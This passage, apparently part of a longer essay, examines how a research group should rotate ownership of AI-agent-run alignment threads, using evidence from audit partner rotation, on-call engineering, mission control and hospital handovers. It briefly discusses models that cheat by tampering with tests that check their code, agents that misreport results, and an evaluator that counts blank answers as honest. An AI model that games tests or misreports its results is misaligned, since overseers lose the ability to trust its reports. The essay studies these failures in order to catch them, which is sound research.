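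This only works if the group can tell whose mistake it was. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) finds that rotating loan officers can also make them perform worse. The outcome depends on whether the bank has hard information, which others can verify, or soft information, which exists mostly in the officer's head. With soft information, the bank can't tell whether the officer or the successor is to blame for a loan that fails, so both have less reason to work hard on it. In the example above, suppose the group would blame the first owner for only a third of the flaws that a successor exposes. The first owner's risk of being blamed then falls from 40% to about 13%, and staying silent about a flaw is again the better choice for them.

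An evaluator's log is hard information, but the thread's conclusion depends more on the soft judgment that a benchmark's questions resemble real cheating than on any single score. The owner can make that judgment easier to attribute by recording, with a date, why they chose each benchmark and what worried them about it. Such a record would have kept the June owner from reviving the benchmark rejected in March.

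Expecting a successor can't show an owner an error they have never noticed, and it doesn't affect the agents, which have no careers to protect. If an agent misreports a result and the owner believes it, rotation can't help until the successor arrives.

### Audit partners

Auditing is the closest thing to a large trial of rotation because the law requires audit partners to rotate. One partner at an audit firm leads the check of a company's accounts and is responsible for it. When that partner changes, the firm, the files and usually much of the team stay, so the new partner is in a similar position to the new owner of a thread whose agents continue working.

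In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shortened the time audit partners could stay with a client, following the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The partner in charge and the partner who reviews the audit must leave a listed company's audit after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. The profession's earlier rule generally allowed seven years and required a two-year break.

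The European Union's Regulation 537/2014 covers listed companies, banks and insurers. Key audit partners must leave a company's audit after at most seven years, or sooner if a member state sets a shorter limit, and stay off it for at least three. Unlike the United States, the EU also makes companies change their audit firm, normally after ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company invites new bids, or 24 if it uses joint auditors. The regulation requires audit firms to replace senior staff gradually rather than the entire team at once.

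The most favourable evidence comes from China. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang examined audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. These were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The first-year rise is what one would expect from a fresh look. The last-year rise looks more like the loan officers' behaviour, since the departing partner had worked on the audit for years and knew that somebody else was about to take it over.

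American studies have mostly had to rely on errors that auditors failed to prevent. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) identified partners from letters between companies and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which sometimes named them. After a rotation, misstatements were no less common than at companies that kept their partner, but companies discovered and announced more restatements, or corrections to accounts they had already published. They also increased their allowances for tax benefits they might never be able to use, which suggests more cautious judgments.

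These findings are compatible. If a company overstates its profit in 2009 and a new partner notices in 2011, the misstatement is counted in 2009 and the discovery in 2011. If discoveries rose and misstatements didn't change, that would mean new partners found some of their predecessors' errors but let through about as many new ones as their predecessors had.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) are more sceptical in the largest American study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*. They used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data included 3,852 changes of partner, about 62% of them mandatory. The 2021 published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, uses 2,385 mandatory rotations, according to CPA Practice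 Advisor.

Gipper and colleagues found no sign that audits get worse the longer a partner stays, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improves them. They checked many measures of audit quality, including restatements, fraud scores, inspectors' findings and accruals, the part of reported profit that isn't yet cash. The sample was large enough to detect a change in accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets per year, or $700,000 for a company with assets of $1 billion.

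### Why the audit studies disagree

The American studies agree on the most relevant finding, that companies announce more restatements after a rotation. Gipper and colleagues found this increase in the two years after a rotation, but concluded that there was little fresh-look benefit because their other measures of audit quality didn't change. All these measures matter when deciding whether the law is worthwhile. But the announcements are the best evidence on whether a newcomer notices a predecessor's mistakes, and they suggest a modest benefit.

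*Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) found better audits in the three years after a mandatory rotation at 273 Chinese listed companies. The improvement was largest in provinces where legal institutions were less developed and the audit market was not dominated by a few firms. Rotation did not improve audits where legal institutions were more developed or a few firms dominated the market. A new partner presumably has less to find when regulators, courts and investors are already watching. By the same reasoning, rotation would help most on research threads that nobody else checks.

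The benefits of the American law are also hard to measure because it applied to every partner. Gipper and colleagues compared early and late years under the rule, not companies with and without it. If partners stay careful for all five years because they expect a successor, quality will be the same throughout, and rotation will seem to make no difference. Five years may also be too short for quality to decline, or American oversight may be strong enough to prevent a decline, as the researchers suggest.

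Total hours also rose in the first year after a partner rotation and then fell steadily, while fees dropped at first and then rose. For larger and more complex clients, the extra partner hours came in the final year before the change, when the incoming partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one. New partners may therefore have found more old errors simply because they and their teams spent longer on the work. A research group could check for this by giving some existing owners the same extra hours and comparing what they find with what new owners find.

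Unplanned changes of owner are particularly misleading. Companies were more likely to restate their accounts in the year before their audit partner left early, but only when the departure had no ordinary reason, such as retirement or promotion. Audit firms apparently move some partners because their audits are poor. A laboratory that changes owners only when a thread is in trouble would find plenty of errors after each change, and might wrongly credit the new owners.

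Replacing more of the people has larger effects, though not all of them are good. When the lead and review partners left together, the new team was more likely to announce a restatement in its first year. When a company changed its audit firm, the new firm more often reported serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls. But inspectors also found more fault with the new firm's first audit, probably because the firm didn't know the client.

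The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* reports that from 2005 to 2024, an average of 29% of companies that reissued accounts because of a major error had changed audit firms in the preceding year, compared with 11% of companies overall. These averages imply that companies with a new audit firm were about three times as likely to announce such an error. But companies with accounting problems are also more likely to lose or dismiss their auditor, so new firms finding errors can't explain all of the difference.

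### Swapping programmers every 90 minutes

Supporters of frequent rotation sometimes cite a much smaller piece of evidence, Belshee's *Promiscuous Pairing and Beginner's Mind* (2005). Arlo Belshee's team at Silver Platter Software, a start-up, wrote all its code in pairs, with two programmers on each task, and tried changing partners at intervals from one hour to three days. Work went fastest when pairs changed every 90 minutes and the person who had been on the task longer left. Each newcomer worked with somebody who had learned the task in the previous 90 minutes, and then taught it to the next person.

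Belshee's explanation is that people who only partly understand a problem try more approaches, because they don't yet know what is supposed to be impossible. The team also worked faster when it gave each task to the least qualified person, though that person still needed the basic abilities that take years to acquire. A comparable owner for the cheating thread would know how to run experiments but wouldn't have worked on cheating.

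The evidence for all this is very weak. One team tried each arrangement for a week or two while running several other experiments. It measured its speed in units of effort it had estimated itself, so it would have appeared faster if its estimates had crept upwards. Everyone knew which arrangement they were testing, and Belshee came up with the explanation after seeing the results. His estimate of about 10% error in one set of comparisons can't account for any of these problems.

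Another team tried the method for a month because its members were burning out before every deadline. *Adventures in Promiscuous Pairing*, its account of the experiment, says that what followed "was not what any of us expected", so it hardly provides the confirmation Belshee's result needed.

Even if the result is right, it only partly supports rotating owners. Belshee measured how quickly programmers finished tasks, and finishing a task quickly takes a different skill from noticing that the task was a mistake. His team also worked faster when everyone was responsible for a task than when one person was. Anyone who uses his data to argue for rotating owners would have to explain why a thread should have a single owner at all.

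### What a new owner inherits from the agents

Rotating the owner of an AI-run thread is meant to catch errors that the current owner has stopped noticing or doesn't want to admit. For this to work, the new owner must be free of whatever caused this, come across evidence of the error, and know enough to recognise it. Otherwise, the error will survive the rotation.

A new owner may miss an error for the same reason the previous one did. The six researchers read the same papers and probably learned from each other what a good experiment looks like. Rotation within the group can't reveal an error that all its members would make, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reason to expect such errors. If any one researcher misses 30% of a thread's errors, and misses are independent, two owners in succession would miss only 9%. But if half of the errors that one researcher misses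 are ones nobody in the group would recognise, two owners would still miss at least 15%.

A new owner will naturally learn a thread by reading what the agents wrote. Those records describe the work in the terms the previous owner gave the agents, and the new owner can adopt this framing without noticing. In the project by Chen and colleagues, each agent began with a briefing that defined the failure, named the benchmarks, gave the model's current scores and suggested what would raise them. Somebody who reads this briefing and the agent's memory file will learn a lot about how to raise the score, but very little about whether that score measures the right thing.

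The agents could not have checked the benchmark's questions anyway, because Chen's rules hid the test examples from them to prevent overfitting. This was sensible, but it means that even a complete and honest record of the agents' work lacks the evidence a new owner most needs. Having the agents write papers before training keeps them from inventing a reason for a method after seeing its score, but the papers lack this evidence too, because the agents take the benchmark for granted.

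A new owner who finds many variations on one idea in the records may also wrongly conclude that it is the only idea worth trying. Of the methods Chen's agents proposed against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those proposed against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In both cases the agents were following the dominant approach in the literature.

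Deleting the records at each handover would avoid this, but the agents seem to benefit from earlier work. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23.3%. Removing the literature survey reduced the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had only one run, so the exact losses are uncertain. It would be better to keep the records and have the new owner read the raw questions and some of the model's answers before opening the agents' summaries.

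Rotation also assumes that a newcomer will recognise an error. Luchins's newcomers only had to subtract 3 from 28, but a new owner may need weeks to learn a thread well enough to recognise an odd result. Newcomers can also make mistakes of their own, as audit firms have in their first audits of a new client. The best successor for the cheating thread is therefore probably someone who has studied a related failure for years but had no part in choosing this thread's benchmark.

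New owners also have less to contribute on some questions than they may expect. Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea, and the results didn't improve. When the benchmark is fixed, agents can explore methods quickly without a person's fresh perspective. A new owner's time is better spent on the benchmark, because the agents can't discover that they are optimising the wrong thing.

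### Deciding whether the first measure was wrong

Suppose the first owner of the cheating thread chose a benchmark of 200 questions. Each question tells the model how its answer will be scored and asks it to choose between the user's real goal and a higher score. After three months, the agents have found a training method that reduces cheating on the benchmark by 30 percentage points. A second owner takes over and wonders whether the benchmark measures cheating at all.

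All three mechanisms could have kept the first owner from asking. After months of reading these scores, the owner may think of "cheating" as whatever the benchmark measures. The owner also chose the benchmark and may have written up results that depend on it. And if nobody was going to inherit the thread, the owner had little reason to record any doubts.

Some flaws are easy to find by reading more questions. If ten of the 200 have a wrong answer key and the first owner read 25 at random before accepting the benchmark, there is about a 25% chance that the first owner saw none of the ten. If the second owner reads a different 25, the chance that both missed all ten falls to about 5%. The first owner could have achieved the same by reading another 25, so this benefit comes from reading more questions, not from rotation.

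A more serious flaw would be present in every question. The benchmark measures which option a model says it would choose, but the group cares about what a model does when it can, for example, rewrite the tests that check its code. The first owner has come across this flaw 25 times without noticing it. A second owner who has watched models tamper with tests might notice it on the first question.

A held-out benchmark, one the agents never optimised against, may not reveal the flaw either. Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the other benchmarks for that failure, but in a different setting. They did so with good reason, because lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different problems, and a fix for one may not fix the other. They also instructed the AI auditor to look for the behaviour that the benchmarks measured. These checks can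 show whether an improvement carries over to new situations, but not whether the researchers chose the right behaviour to measure.

The second owner therefore needs a test that doesn't share the first owner's definition. They could give both models 100 coding tasks in which a model could tamper with the tests. Suppose the original model cheats on 40 and the trained model on 35. The 95% interval for the true change is wide, from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 8. The result is still enough to conclude that the 30-point improvement doesn't carry over to tampering, but not that the training was useless.

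The first owner can reasonably reply that choosing a higher score over the user's goal is also cheating, and that no one promised the thread would stop models from rewriting tests. In that case the benchmark was sound but the conclusion was too broad. The second owner should take this reply seriously, because new owners have their own reasons to prefer a new measure. Before the coding test, the second owner can guard against that by writing down what result would vindicate the old benchmark and showing it to the first owner.

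If the group changes the measure, it doesn't have to start again, because Chen's agents saved the code with every result they posted. Each method took about half an hour to train, so retraining 150 old methods to score them on the coding tasks would take about 75 GPU-hours, plus evaluation time. Some methods that the agents abandoned months ago because they barely changed the old score may reduce tampering more than the one the first owner reported.

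## How on-call teams and hospitals hand over responsibility

The second owner of the cheating thread can use saved code to rescore old methods, but may learn of the first owner's doubts about those methods only if the two researchers talk. On-call teams, control rooms and hospitals have this kind of conversation every day. Their experience shows what people tend to leave out, and how colleagues can tell who is in charge during a handover.

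### How an on-call rotation works

In an on-call rotation, members of a team take turns responding to alarms. *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book on running reliable services, describes the system its engineers use for products such as Search and Gmail. An alarm, or page, goes to the phone of the engineer on call, who must be ready to act within about 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. These limits follow from how reliable the service has to be. A service that may be down for only 0.01% of a quarter can fail for about 13 minutes in that time, so an engineer who takes 15 minutes to respond to an outage will miss the target.

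One engineer, the primary, responds first. Many teams also have a secondary, who either takes the pages the primary misses or handles less urgent work. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* explains that a single person takes the pages partly to avoid the bystander effect, another name for the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané found.

Google's engineers spend no more than a quarter of their time on call, so a team that always has two people on call needs at least eight members (2 ÷ 0.25). Teams in two time zones can share the work to avoid night shifts, and each team should have at least six members. Google also caps incidents at two per 12-hour shift, because each takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing bugs and writing a report.

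Google's *On-Call*, a chapter of the later workbook, describes a hypothetical team that regularly gets five incidents per 12-hour shift. Each incident takes six hours of work, so every shift brings 30 hours of work. The engineers only have time to limit the immediate damage, so the causes remain and set off more alarms.

Too few alarms are also a problem. According to Google, engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the system, become too confident or not confident enough, and discover what they don't know only during an incident. The company wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, and has teams act out past failures for practice. The deputy of a quiet research thread could lose touch too. The thread's owner might occasionally show the deputy the evidence from just before a past mistake and ask what they would have done.

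These rules come from one company's experience rather than from experiments. They also suit systems whose failures are easy to recognise, and many research failures are hard to spot.

### What an alarm doesn't cover

In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson, an engineer, describes being on call as a temporary responsibility he shares with everyone else in the rotation, and he hopes nothing happens during his shift. The owner of a research thread who hoped for the same would be doing the job badly, because the owner is supposed to ask for the experiment that might overturn the result. Ownership also lasts weeks or months rather than hours or days, and it covers the direction of the work rather than alarms.

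The group of six could use both. Each week, one researcher would respond to alarms from all twelve threads, such as an alert that a run has used ten times its budget. That person could pause any thread, but only its owner could restart it or change what the agents do. Each researcher would be on call one week in six. Adding a second on-call researcher would raise this to one week in three, which is above Google's limit, so the deputies might serve as backup for their own threads instead.

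The person on call must also know when to pause a thread and who makes that decision. In July 2026, OpenAI staff saw early signs of a problem during an evaluation, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later said it would change how it pages people, set a time limit after which it pauses the activity, and clarify who owns the work and who may decide what.

Louder alarms alone would not address this, because staff had already noticed something. A time limit helps most if it applies whenever nobody has made a decision. Suppose an alarm on the cheating thread goes off at 11 p.m. and nobody looks at it until 7 a.m. If the thread's agents worked at the pace of those in Chen's project, they could try 25 more methods overnight. With a one-hour limit, they would try about three before stopping. If the alarm turned out to be false, the thread would have lost seven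 hours of progress.

A time limit can't help if somebody looks at the alarm and wrongly decides to continue. In an example from Google, an alert goes off for the fourth time in a week, and a tired engineer assumes that it came from an outside system because the previous three did. The group could require whoever is on call to pause the thread unless they can explain this particular alarm within the hour. The on-call researcher then wouldn't have to prove that something is wrong before waking the owner or stopping a colleague's work.

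### Ten minutes in mission control

Shift changes can be dangerous even when no alarm has gone off. Parke, Hobbs and Kanki write in *Passing the Baton* that errors and accidents in fast-changing industries are disproportionately common after a shift handover.

*Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson and Woods, 2001) studied 16 handovers at NASA's Johnson Space Center during a shuttle mission. Incoming controllers looked at the displays and read recent log entries, then spoke for about ten minutes with the person they were replacing. The two worked side by side for an hour so the outgoing controller could correct misunderstandings.

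Only eight of the 75 questions at these handovers, or one for every two handovers, were attempts to detect an error, such as "Do you know that for sure?" People used the rest to start a topic, get details or confirm that the listener had understood. A newcomer is therefore likely to spend most of the conversation catching up, even in a control room where mistakes can kill people. The new owner of a research thread could ask how the previous owner knows each main result is right.

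Outgoing controllers also explained their position on decisions that might come up again. One, for example, thought that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during the shuttle's return to Earth. The incoming controller could then defend that recommendation if somebody reopened the question. The June owner had no such explanation, because the owner who rejected a benchmark in March told nobody why.

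Mission control also prepared people who were not on shift. Each day, the two on-call controllers had to get a 15-minute update so that they could take over quickly. Patterson and Woods found that prior knowledge mattered in these conversations, and that controllers who missed updates could be unprepared. A deputy who hears about the cheating thread for 15 minutes each week will need much less explanation if its owner suddenly leaves.

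The 16 handovers were not a typical sample. Woods told Ohio State News that one reason for studying mission control was that NASA already updated its incoming workers very well.

Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, looked for 21 handover strategies in mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and a Toronto ambulance dispatch centre. They found 19 in at least one setting. In all four settings, the outgoing and incoming workers normally spoke face to face, could ask questions, and put off other actions until the handover was finished. They also made it obvious who was in charge. At the ambulance centre, a dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in one's headphones before the outgoing colleague had handed over.

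The strategies that seem most useful for research were less common. Only mission control staff routinely wrote a summary before the handover, explained their position on possible changes of plan, or scheduled an overlap between shifts. The other workers had less need to, since a screen can show where every ambulance is, whereas a researcher has to explain why they distrust a benchmark.

Patterson and colleagues did not measure whether any of the strategies worked, and they relied mostly on observations they had collected for other purposes. They thought automatic logs could support a conversation but not replace it, because the logs of the time didn't highlight unexpected events or urgent priorities. Today's agents can write summaries that try to highlight these. But the AI reviewer in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues buried the fatal objections among minor ones, so the outgoing owner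 should still say which problems matter most.

### A fixed format for handovers in nine hospitals

Nobody in the four settings repeated the information back during a handover or covered the topics in the same order every time. Both later became part of I-PASS, the hospital handover programme described in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced it for residents (doctors in specialist training) at nine children's hospitals and departments in the United States and Canada.

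The letters in I-PASS stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates what they have heard. Residents also attended workshops, practised with simulated cases, used standard forms and received feedback from senior doctors.

Starmer's team compared six months before the programme with the same calendar months after its introduction, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries caused by such errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable injuries barely changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Spoken handovers took only slightly longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

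The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the residents had been trained yet. Two doctors who didn't know this then classified each suspected error. This reduces the risk of bias but can't correct for errors the nurses never reported.

The results also varied widely between hospitals. Two started with more than twice the average error rate and improved greatly. Excluding those two, the overall rate fell 13%, from about 17.3 to 15.1 errors per 100 admissions. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant improvement, although their residents' handovers became more complete. Errors in taking patients' histories and examining them dropped from 43 to zero. Better handovers may have prevented some of these errors, but because they disappeared completely, it is hard to dismiss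 other explanations, such as a change in how staff classified errors.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers to evaluate a similar programme in orthopaedic surgery. Eighteen months after the programme began, eight of nine parts of the handover had improved, but readmissions and several complications had not changed significantly. Some of these outcomes may be too rare for a study of this size to detect an improvement. Still, completed handover forms wouldn't be enough to show that a laboratory's research had improved.

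In Starmer's study, diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, while medication errors, the most common kind, did not change significantly. Judging a research thread is more like making a diagnosis than giving the right dose, so the handover format is worth copying, though handing over a thread with three months of history will take far more than two and a half minutes.

### When a doctor leaves the ward

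A resident who goes home for the night usually returns to the same patients, but a resident who finishes a rotation leaves them permanently. The end-of-rotation handover is therefore more like a transfer of ownership than the nightly one.

*Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients* (Denson, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) examined 230,701 discharges from ten American veterans' hospitals between 2008 and 2014. Patients whose intern (a first-year doctor) changed were more likely to die in hospital than other patients, whether or not a more senior resident also changed. Deaths in hospital were not significantly higher when only the senior resident changed, but deaths within 30 and 90 days were higher after every type of change.

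Patients who stay longer are more likely to be there when the doctors change, and they are often sicker. Suppose doctors change every 28 days and the change does no harm. Suppose 900 patients stay for three days and have a 1% risk of death, while 100 stay for 14 days and have a 5% risk. About 11% of the short-stay patients and 50% of the long-stay patients will experience a change. About 2.4% of the patients who experience a change will die, compared with 1.2% of the others.

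Denson and colleagues adjusted for length of stay and other differences, but sicker patients may differ in ways that hospital records don't capture. So they also compared patients admitted in the two days before a change with patients admitted on the same days of the week two weeks later. These groups should be much more alike, and their death rates did not differ significantly. This comparison was smaller and could have missed a modest effect, but its result makes a large effect less likely.

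Readers can easily miss this second result because the I.M. Matters headline, *End-of-rotation handoffs associated with in-hospital mortality, study finds* (2016), mentions only the first. The odds ratios of 1.11 and 1.17 in the study's abstract describe how the difference in deaths grew after new limits on residents' working hours in 2011, not how much a change of doctor raises the risk of death.

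A later study of more than 95,000 patients, *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days*, found no increase in deaths or transfers to critical care within a week of a change of residents. Patients did stay 0.13 to 0.20 days longer, which adds up to between 330 and 500 extra days a year for the roughly 2,500 patients affected annually at the four hospitals. New residents may have hesitated to discharge patients they didn't know, or needed time to understand the previous doctor's reasoning. Having residents and their supervisors change on different days did not significantly reduce the extra time in hospital.

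*Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes* studied French intensive care units, where residents change every six months. It found no significant effect on overall deaths in the first month after a change, but more deaths among the less severely ill. This could be a chance result in one subgroup. It could also mean that experienced doctors watch the sickest patients closely during a change and leave the others to newcomers. If so, a laboratory should be careful when handing over threads that seem to be going well.

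For the cheating thread, delay is the more likely harm. A new owner may keep a weak method running for another week because stopping it feels premature. The agents doing the daily work stay when the owner changes, whereas a patient loses the intern when interns hand over. Keeping the same agents might make the transfer safer, but an intern can speak up about a doubtful diagnosis, and agents may not recognise one.

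Most of this research concerns trainees. *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* notes that there is little large-scale evidence on fully trained doctors, who may get less instruction in handing over patients. Experienced researchers may similarly assume they don't need a handover procedure.

### Changing anaesthetists during an operation

Two studies of anaesthetists show that ordinary records can mislead. In 2018, Philip Jones and colleagues published an analysis of about 313,000 major operations in Ontario. In 1.9% of them, one anaesthetist handed the patient over to another and did not return. Within 30 days, 44% of these patients had died, gone back to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients and operations reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points.

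In 2022, Melanie Meersch and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned about 1,800 patients in Germany either to keep one anaesthetist throughout their operation or to be handed over to another partway through. The same kinds of bad outcome occurred in 30% of patients with a handover and 33% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.8 percentage points fewer patients with bad outcomes after a handover to 1.9 points more. This result is hard to reconcile with the harm that the Ontario records suggested, although it does not show that handovers are harmless.

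The most obvious explanation is that handovers in Ontario were not random. Operations with complications take longer, so they are more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift. Researchers can adjust for the planned procedure and the patient's age, but records may not show how badly the first two hours went. The two studies also covered different patients and hospitals, and a planned handover in a trial may go better than an improvised one at the end of a long day.

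A laboratory can make the same mistake with its own records. Suppose it changes owners only after a thread has run for three months, and easy threads finish in two. Then only hard threads change owners, and the records will show more errors in rotated threads even if the new owners are excellent. A fairer comparison would take all the threads still running at six weeks and randomly choose which ones change owners.

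Planned rotation resembles the handovers in the German trial more than those in the Ontario records, which is encouraging. But an incoming anaesthetist can see the patient's heart rate and blood pressure on a monitor, and the operation ends within hours. The trial doesn't show what happens when a researcher inherits a poor decision made two months earlier.

### Handing over the cheating thread

A handover of the cheating thread could start with the first owner telling the agents to finish their current runs without starting new ones. This delays the thread a little, but keeps the record from growing while the new owner reads it. The first owner should also finish any urgent decision before leaving. In mission control, one outgoing controller kept responsibility for several extra hours because a fault was still undiagnosed.

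The outgoing owner then writes a short note. An agent can supply links and check dates, but the owner should choose what to include and put the most important points first. The note for this thread might contain these entries.

| Part of the note | Example |
|---|---|
| Open question | Does the fall in cheating carry over to coding tasks where the model can edit the tests? |
| Abandoned approach, and why | We dropped a benchmark in March because its questions were too easy. Reconsider it only with harder ones. |
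| Doubt about the agents' results | The best score comes from one run, and nobody has repeated it. |
| Result still to come | Two runs finish on Thursday. The new owner will read the scores. |
| Plan if something goes wrong | If the repeat run shows less than half the improvement, stop using the method. |

The entry about pending results prevents a common gap in responsibility. In a case from AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety resource, an emergency department admitted a patient to another ward before the platelet count came back. At the end of the shift, the emergency doctor told the next one that the patient was already "admitted". If the laboratory phones the emergency department with an alarming count, the doctor who answers has good reason to think someone else is dealing with it.

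The new owner looks at some raw questions and answers from the benchmark before reading the note. The two owners then meet, with the deputy listening. The new owner asks how the first owner knows each main result is right. At the end, the new owner states the thread's main assumption, what would overturn its conclusion and what they plan to do first. The first owner corrects any mistakes.

The overlap can follow the way Google moved three services from a team in Kirkland, Washington, to a new team in California. The new team practised about two dozen skills and studied recent failures. After two months, its three more experienced members began to shadow the old team's shifts. At three months, they became the primary responders, with the old team as backup. The new hires joined the rotation later. Google reports that the services stayed reliable and that the new team cut machine costs by 40%.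 The order of the steps makes sense, but this is one company's account of a success, so it can't show which steps were necessary.

On the cheating thread, the new owner might spend a week watching the first owner make decisions and explain them, while the first owner remains responsible. The new owner would then take over responsibility, and for two more weeks the first owner would watch and answer questions without instructing the agents. If both could redirect the agents at once, each might assume the other had checked the latest result.

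The new owner chooses when to take responsibility. In air traffic control, the incoming controller should accept responsibility only when completely satisfied that they are aware of the whole situation, according to *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*. No one can know everything about a three-month research thread, so its new owner should instead be able to explain the main points and list what they haven't checked.

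GitLab's *Handoffs and Continuity*, a guide for the software company's own on-call engineers, defines a handoff as a formal transfer of responsibility. For the cheating thread, the new owner can make the transfer formal by writing to the whole group, "I accept this thread from 2 p.m. today. I haven't checked the evaluator's code." The group gives the new owner control of the agents and removes the first owner's control at the same time. For the acceptance to mean much, a new owner who isn't ready must be able to refuse without embarrassment.

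### An error from before the handover

Suppose that in April the first owner approved an evaluator that counts blank answers as honest. The second owner accepts the thread on 1 June. On 20 June, the second owner notices that the trained model leaves many answers blank, so part of its measured improvement is false. Another thread has already used the result.

The second owner answers for the thread as it stands now. They have to stop any runs that depend on the evaluator, correct the claim, and warn the owner of the other thread. Having had no part in the April decision doesn't excuse a delay in June. The first owner can no longer stop the agents, so the damage won't be repaired if the second owner waits for the first to do it.

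The first owner still owes the group an explanation of why they approved the evaluator in April and how they tested it. Moving to another thread doesn't end this duty, just as changing jobs doesn't release an author from questions about an old paper. They may have a good explanation. If the model never left answers blank before training, a careful person could have read dozens of answers and seen nothing wrong.

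The second owner must also explain what they did between 1 and 20 June. Baum and colleagues emphasise the opportunity to take precautions, which the second owner had from the handover onward. On 2 June they had hardly had time to read the evaluator's code, and had openly said so. By 20 June they should be able to say why they looked at other things first. If they presented the 30-point improvement to the group on 10 June as an established result, they are as responsible for that claim as if they had owned the thread since April.

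The case changes if the first owner knew about the blank answers and left them out of the note. Patterson and colleagues mention a 1995 operation in which surgeons in Tampa amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King. A clerk had entered the wrong leg in the records, and one contributing cause was that a nurse's handover to a colleague left this out. An owner who withholds a known flaw is similarly responsible for much of what follows, because the successor has no reason to look for it. If the note did mention the blank answers and the second owner ignored the warning, the second owner is responsible for the damage since 1 June.

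The head of the group may also be accountable. If they allowed one afternoon for the handover and gave the second owner three other threads the same week, both owners have a fair complaint.

When the group reviews the error, it could borrow Google's practice of writing a detailed timeline of events that does not blame individuals, which makes it easier for people to report their mistakes. But the timeline should still record who made each decision, or owners would lose the incentive for candour that Hertzberg's loan officers had.

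The group can keep the incentive and still be lenient by treating flaws disclosed before a handover differently from flaws discovered afterwards. In the earlier example, an owner who was unlikely to be found out did better to stay silent about a flaw. If the group promises not to hold flaws listed in the handover note against the person who lists them, even a small chance of exposure makes honesty the better choice. The promise should cover only honest mistakes, so that an owner who faked a result can't escape the consequences by mentioning it on the last day.

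## How often to rotate, and what to use instead

A careful handover of the cheating thread takes about three weeks and the attention of two researchers. How often the group should do this, if at all, depends on how quickly an owner's judgment gets worse, which nobody has measured.

### Rotation as a remedy for fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, offers the most direct proposal for people who supervise AI agents. They suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. They also suggest that several people supervise a long or high-stakes job in shifts so that each can rest. Finally, an organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output and give anyone who misses them a break, more training or a different task. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray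 scans of real bags.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures or say how often people should rotate. They took the measures from research on automation, mainly as ways to prevent fatigue and overreliance on AI. Most of them don't change who answers for the work. A researcher who spends an afternoon writing code by hand still owns the same two threads afterward. A rested owner may read more carefully, but won't necessarily question a benchmark they chose.

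One of the experiments they cite supports doing some work by hand. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy asked people in a flight simulation to monitor an automated engine display while doing two other tasks. Participants caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards caught more failures than those whose task had stayed automated. The same people improved, so the experiment isn't evidence that someone else should have taken over.

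### A model of the best interval

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. It measures losses in weeks of a fully informed owner's judgment. A new owner starts with none of this judgment and gains it steadily over a ramp-up time of r weeks, which costs r/2 weeks. The handover itself costs another h weeks. The owner also develops blind spots at a rate of b, so that after t weeks they miss a share b × t of what an equally informed newcomer would notice. Over a term of T weeks, blind spots cost bT²/2 weeks. Adding these costs and dividing by T gives the average loss:

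average loss = (r/2 + h)/T + bT/2

A longer term spreads the cost of the handover over more weeks but gives blind spots more time to grow. The average loss is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens at:

T = √((r + 2h)/b)

Suppose ramp-up takes four weeks, the handover takes one week, and blind spots grow by one percentage point a week (b = 0.01). The best term is then √(6/0.01), or about 24 weeks, with an average loss of 24.5%. The loss changes little with a shorter or longer term. It is 26.8% at 16 weeks and 26.3% at 36 weeks, so the group can postpone a handover by a month to let an experiment finish.

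The rate at which blind spots grow matters much more:

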